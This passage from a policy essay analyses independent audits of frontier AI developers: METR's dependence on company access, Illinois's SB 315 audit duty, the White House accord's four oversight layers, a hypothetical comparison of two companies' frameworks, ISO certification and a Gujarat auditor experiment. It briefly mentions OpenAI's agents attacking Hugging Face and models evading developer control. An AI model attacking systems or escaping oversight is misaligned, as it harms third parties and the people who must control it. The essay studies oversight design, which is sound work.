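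METR replies that early access is valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more data when asked and set a strong precedent. It admits it considered future access while editing the report, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, but that it stands by its claims and conclusions. It had said much the same about the Frontier Risk Report.

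Both sides have a point, but "in any sense" goes too far. A report that OpenAI fully controlled probably would not have included a long account of what METR could not check, and most of the critics' complaints come from that account. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, even though Anthropic held a veto. The harder test would be publishing a finding that could force a company to stop using a profitable model, which METR has not done in these engagements. Outsiders can't tell whether METR found no such problem or the terms kept it from looking in the right place.

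Dependence on the companies' goodwill probably limits the questions METR investigates more than it distorts the facts it reports. METR can check a sentence about the message board against the messages, but it can't check a training process it never saw. The most awkward questions for OpenAI were all outside the scope of METR's report on the company. Refusing a fee doesn't solve this problem, because METR still depends on the companies for data. Clients pay platform auditors in the EU, but those auditors have a legal right to the data.

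METR could fix some of these problems by contract. It could insist on being free to announce each engagement, as it was with Anthropic, and refuse to let companies withdraw quietly. It could also list every question it proposed that the company rejected. But a company that dislikes those terms can still decline to take part, unless an outside obligation, such as the Illinois audit duty or the White House accord commitments, gives it a reason to accept an auditor.

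## Audits of frontier AI companies under Illinois law and the White House accord

Starting on January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement is part of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. California and New York regulate the same companies in much the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but neither requires independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

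In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, and they have until December 31 to do so. METR could examine AI companies only on terms the companies accepted. A company covered by the Illinois law can no longer refuse an audit, but it still chooses and pays the auditor and writes most of the rules the auditor judges it by.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

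The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the duty begins has 90 days to hire an auditor. Because the test is revenue, a start-up with billions in investment but no sales would not need an audit, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

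The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
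- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must also follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

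The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also requires companies to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and to regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of any risk assessments of internal use. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how the company follows its framework. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the duty as a yearly audit of developers' compliance, and readers could easily take this to mean compliance with the whole Act.

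The omission matters because developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a company took three weeks to report one, an auditor would have to examine its procedures for responding to incidents, since the framework must describe them, but would not have to check when the company filed the report. Illinois law is stricter about federal rules, which a developer may follow instead of the state's own only if they require outside audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessments.

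### Access, independence and the report

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. METR had no such legal right. The wording is less specific than the EU's rules for platform audits, which mention staff, premises and testing environments. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents, so an auditor who wants to run a model would have to argue that the word covers the model too.

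Developers may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on their premises and restricting copying and note-taking. These rules are reasonable because a leaked description of how to get past a model's safeguards could be dangerous. But an auditor's notes are the main record of the evidence behind a conclusion. Without them, a second auditor can't check the work, and the first may struggle to defend it a year later.

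Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", limit how long an auditor may keep the same client, or bar an auditor from selling the company other services. The EU's platform rules do limit tenure and bar other services. PwC, which agreed in 2024 to resell ChatGPT to businesses, is a hard case. Whether a share of the revenue from OpenAI's product is a financial interest in OpenAI is a legal question, but few readers would call PwC independent of the company.

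In the report, the auditor must:

- say whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- describe and explain any material deviations, with any recommendations for better compliance;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and enough power;
- name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest;
- explain the method and the information reviewed.

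The lead auditor signs the audit report. The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance, so two auditors could both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work. Readers may be able to see that difference only in the methods section of each report.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions", so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without reading the most sensitive findings. METR told readers whether the material companies removed from its reports was important. An Illinois auditor could do the same,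 but the Act doesn't require it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost at least about that much, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The public report is probably a stronger incentive, because customers, insurers and people suing the company can read it.

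The auditor has no deadline to finish. The duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who started that month would have only weeks of compliance to examine. However, large developers should already have frameworks under the other states' laws.

### The four layers of the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies, listed by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

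1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
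4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design is close to the three lines that banks use, with an outside auditor added. Its best feature is the fourth layer, since an auditor who reports only to managers depends on them to pass on bad news. Companies have had trouble with the second layer. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported around the time of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An internal team of the kind the accord describes might have raised the same concerns and also been ignored, unless it could delay a test or a launch.

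The accord had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
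| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could point out which draft standards are too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge the company by them, and may be reluctant to admit that they were bad.

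The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. But the White House statement has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring a model is itself a control, so if the company comes to rely on the auditor's staff to watch the model's behaviour every day, somebody else needs to check their work. The press statement may just be loosely worded, but the contracts will have to define the auditor's job.

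Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The four layers and the December dates also include no duty to publish the auditor's report, no minimum level of access and no rule about conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise even if it hired an auditor on December 31, gave it a narrow scope and kept the results private.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced any way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start". The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Mascellino.

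Illinois law could give the accord some legal force without action by Congress. If a company writes the accord's commitments into its published framework, breaking them violates state law. A cautious company therefore has a reason to leave them out, although doing so would look inconsistent with having publicly signed the accord at the White House.

### Two companies with the same model

Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, are both subject to the Illinois audit. Alder's framework has this sentence about hacking:

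> Before major releases, we assess cyber risk and apply the safeguards we consider appropriate.

Birch's framework says:

> Before every release, we give the model 200 hacking tasks. If it completes more than 40, we do not release it until outside testers have spent 100 hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed.

The companies train equally capable models, each of which completes 46 of the 200 tasks. Both companies are in a hurry. Alder adds a filter that its engineers like and releases its model without outside testing. Birch adds the same filter and hires outside testers, who fail to get past it, but Birch releases its model after 60 hours instead of 100.

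| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| Outside testing of safeguards | None | 60 hours |
| Kept its published commitment | Yes | No |
| Possible fine | None | Up to $1 million |

Birch did more than Alder to find out whether its model was safe, but Birch's auditor will have to report a deviation, while Alder gets a clean report. Birch's lawyers will probably suggest wording next year's framework more like Alder's.

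The Act lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Birch could drop the 100-hour rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and tell the public on March 31. A medical device maker with a predetermined change plan generally needs the FDA's agreement before it changes a test it might fail. Illinois has no equivalent requirement, but an auditor could compare the date of each change with the dates of the company's test results and releases, and report any changes made suspiciously close to them.

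The Act offers some protection against vague frameworks. A framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous abilities, and an auditor could reasonably find that Alder's sentence doesn't. But the Act only requires the company to describe an approach, so Alder could add that a committee of experts considers each model case by case. The auditor would then have to confirm only that the committee met.

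The auditor has more room to criticise Alder in the assessment of internal controls, because the Act doesn't tie this part of the report to the wording of the framework. An auditor could write that Alder kept its promise but had no reliable way to tell whether its filter worked. How often auditors make such criticisms will depend on how much they want to be rehired.

Auditors could also publish how many commitments they were able to test. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a framework with 60 commitments. Alder's auditor can test 12 and finds that the company kept all 12. Birch's auditor can test 50 and finds that the company kept 47. If the reports give only the success rates, Alder scores 100 percent and Birch 94. The full counts would show that Alder's auditor could not test 48 of the company's commitments. Auditors could include these counts in the methods section without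 any change to the law.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report helps show what an Illinois audit would catch. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a reassuring one. An Illinois auditor with the unredacted answers would have a reason to compare them with the published report, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. METR's larger objection was to relying on the survey at all. If Anthropic's framework had promised only to assess the risk, Anthropic would have met that commitment by running the survey.

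### The case for a modest start

Companies can have legitimate reasons for vague wording. Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20 of 200 hacking tasks or 40, or whether the tasks resemble what criminals do. Tests also stop being informative as models improve, as happened with Anthropic's autonomy tests, and a company legally bound to an obsolete test would have to keep running it or keep amending its framework. If the legislature had set the thresholds itself, they could have been out of date before the first audit.

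Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company did what it publicly said it would do. This check is modest, but an auditor can often complete it from records, and before these state laws a company could quietly abandon a safety promise without breaking any rule about frameworks. New York City's hiring law shows the risk of relying on an exact calculation instead, because a tool that chose candidates at random could do well on it.

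A modest audit duty also gives auditors practice. Few people have examined a frontier developer from the inside with a legal right to its records. After two or three rounds of audits, some auditors will know which records exist, how long a test takes to repeat and where companies tend to cut corners. In the EU, the first platform audits were often poor, but they at least made some of the platforms' benchmarks public.

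This defence is persuasive for the first few years. It depends on the criteria becoming stricter over time, but the example of Alder and Birch suggests that companies will have a reason to loosen them. The Act's main remedy is a yearly report, starting in 2029, that the state's emergency management agency must publish with any changes to the law it recommends. The agency would know much more about what to recommend if auditors told it which commitments they couldn't test.

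Frameworks must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Outside standards could keep frameworks from getting weaker. However, under the accord the six signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so the companies could write both the best practices and the frameworks that adopt them. The companies should take part because they know their models best, but people who don't work for them should also have a say in the result.

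### Which auditing standards exist

The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for auditing financial statements. These rules cover how to plan the work, weigh evidence and report on a set of accounts, but they don't cover how to test whether a language model can help someone build a weapon.

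Other standards are closer to the task. The AICPA has separate attestation standards, with a section on checking whether an organisation has complied with a law or contract. The IAASB's standard for assurance engagements would fit too. Government auditors in the United States follow the Government Accountability Office's "Yellow Book", which also covers audits of how well a programme works. Any of these would help an Illinois auditor plan the audit, document the evidence and deal with disagreements.

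Vague commitments could also make it harder for Alder to get a clean report. Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an accountant may accept a job only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A commitment to use "the safeguards we consider appropriate" is not measurable, so an accountant who applied the rule strictly would have to ask Alder for something more precise or turn the work down. Alder could reply that the criteria are the requirements of the Act itself, and accountants generally presume that criteria set by law are suitable. It could also hire an auditor who isn't an accountant. The Act allows this, and probably has to, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work at organisations like METR.

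Auditors have well-established standards for how to audit but almost none for what a frontier model should be able to pass. Two honest auditors could follow the same professional rules, and one might spend a week reading documents while the other spent three months repeating the company's tests. The AI Assurance Levels, which are still only a proposal, would give readers a name for that difference.

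### What an ISO certificate covers

A company might cite an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that it already has independent oversight. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation must write an AI policy, set objectives, assess risks, consider the effects of its systems on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which it needs and explains why it left out the others.

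Certification usually takes two stages. Auditors from a certification body first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to check whether people follow the procedures. If a procedure requires a risk assessment before each release, an auditor might choose five releases and ask for the assessment of each. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

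Suppose one of those assessments concludes that a model could help an amateur hacker break into a hospital's network, and the authorized manager reads it, accepts the risk in writing and approves the release. The company has followed its procedure, so the auditor may have nothing to object to. An auditor who thought the decision reckless might question how the company sets its limits for acceptable risk, but the standard leaves those limits to the company. The Illinois framework has the same weakness and covers far fewer kinds of harm.

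ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to ISO's general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The general rules require impartiality, so a certifier can't help a company set up its management system and then certify it. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to use people who understand AI and to allow enough time for the client's size and complexity. This should prevent the worst certificates, which rest on a brief checklist review by someone with no machine-learning experience. But the auditor still examines the management system, and neither standard requires anyone to run the model to see what it does.

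Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before METR found that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research. The two outcomes are compatible because a certifier would check that Anthropic had a way of assessing the risk and used it, whereas METR checked whether the answers justified the conclusion.

Certification could still save an Illinois auditor some work. The Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, and recent certification records would show who approves releases, how the company tracks problems and whether it fixes them. The auditor could then spend more of the budget repeating tests. The auditor should check the certificate's scope before relying on it, because a company can have one product or department certified and leave out the research teams that train its models.

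### The experiment in Gujarat

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, as New York City and the EU do. This may make auditors lenient, but that is hard to prove because companies with lenient auditors may differ from other companies in many ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

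Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited the plant, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client, and the regulator rarely checked the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, starting in 2009. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the others with the old one. The new system changed four things:

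- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants no longer chose them.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Audits under the old system were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors may have made up passing results.

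Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from finding more honest or skilful auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mostly from the plants with the highest readings. This makes sense because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

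### How far the result carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in Illinois, and it may already have affected the EU's platform audits. X replaced an auditor that had criticised its risk assessment, and the next auditor gave no conclusion on the same duties. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the results of the Gujarat experiment.

Audits of frontier developers also differ greatly from those in Gujarat, which had a legal limit for particulates of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An engineer with the right equipment could measure any chimney against that limit. The auditors knew how to find the right answer and often chose not to report it. An honest auditor of a frontier developer may still not know whether a model is dangerous, and changing who pays the auditor won't fix that. It also won't fix Alder's framework, because a randomly assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee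 would still have to conclude that Alder had applied the safeguards it considered appropriate.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have produced most of the 80 percent improvement, or it may have had little effect without the repeat measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller improvement.

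Random assignment would be hard in Illinois. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but only a handful of companies will meet the Illinois definition, and perhaps a handful of organisations could audit them well. If a lottery gave Birch an auditor that had advised it the year before, or one without the staff to test for biological risks, the state would have to draw again. A more practical rule might let the state choose from three qualified candidates and require a company to explain publicly why it is dismissing an auditor. Developers could object that an emergency management agency isn't equipped to judge who is qualified, or that officials might choose an auditor for political reasons. Both concerns are fair, but they are reasons to have an independent body choose the auditor, since leaving the choice to the company would be no safer.

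Central payment would be much easier. Under the Act, each large developer already pays a share of the cost of administering it. Illinois could collect audit fees in the same way and pay auditors a fixed amount for each audit. The companies would still pay for the audits, but an auditor's income would no longer depend on pleasing the company it audits.

Repeat checks may carry over best, at least for the parts of an audit that involve testing. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 100 tests of a model, and 20 are wrong. If a second team repeats five tests chosen at random, it has a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. With ten tests, the chance is 90 percent. Because a model's answers vary, the second team would need to run each test several times before concluding that the auditor made a mistake. It would also need the same version of the model, which the company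 may have deactivated by then, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The Act requires companies to keep the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but it does not require them to keep the model that the auditor tested.
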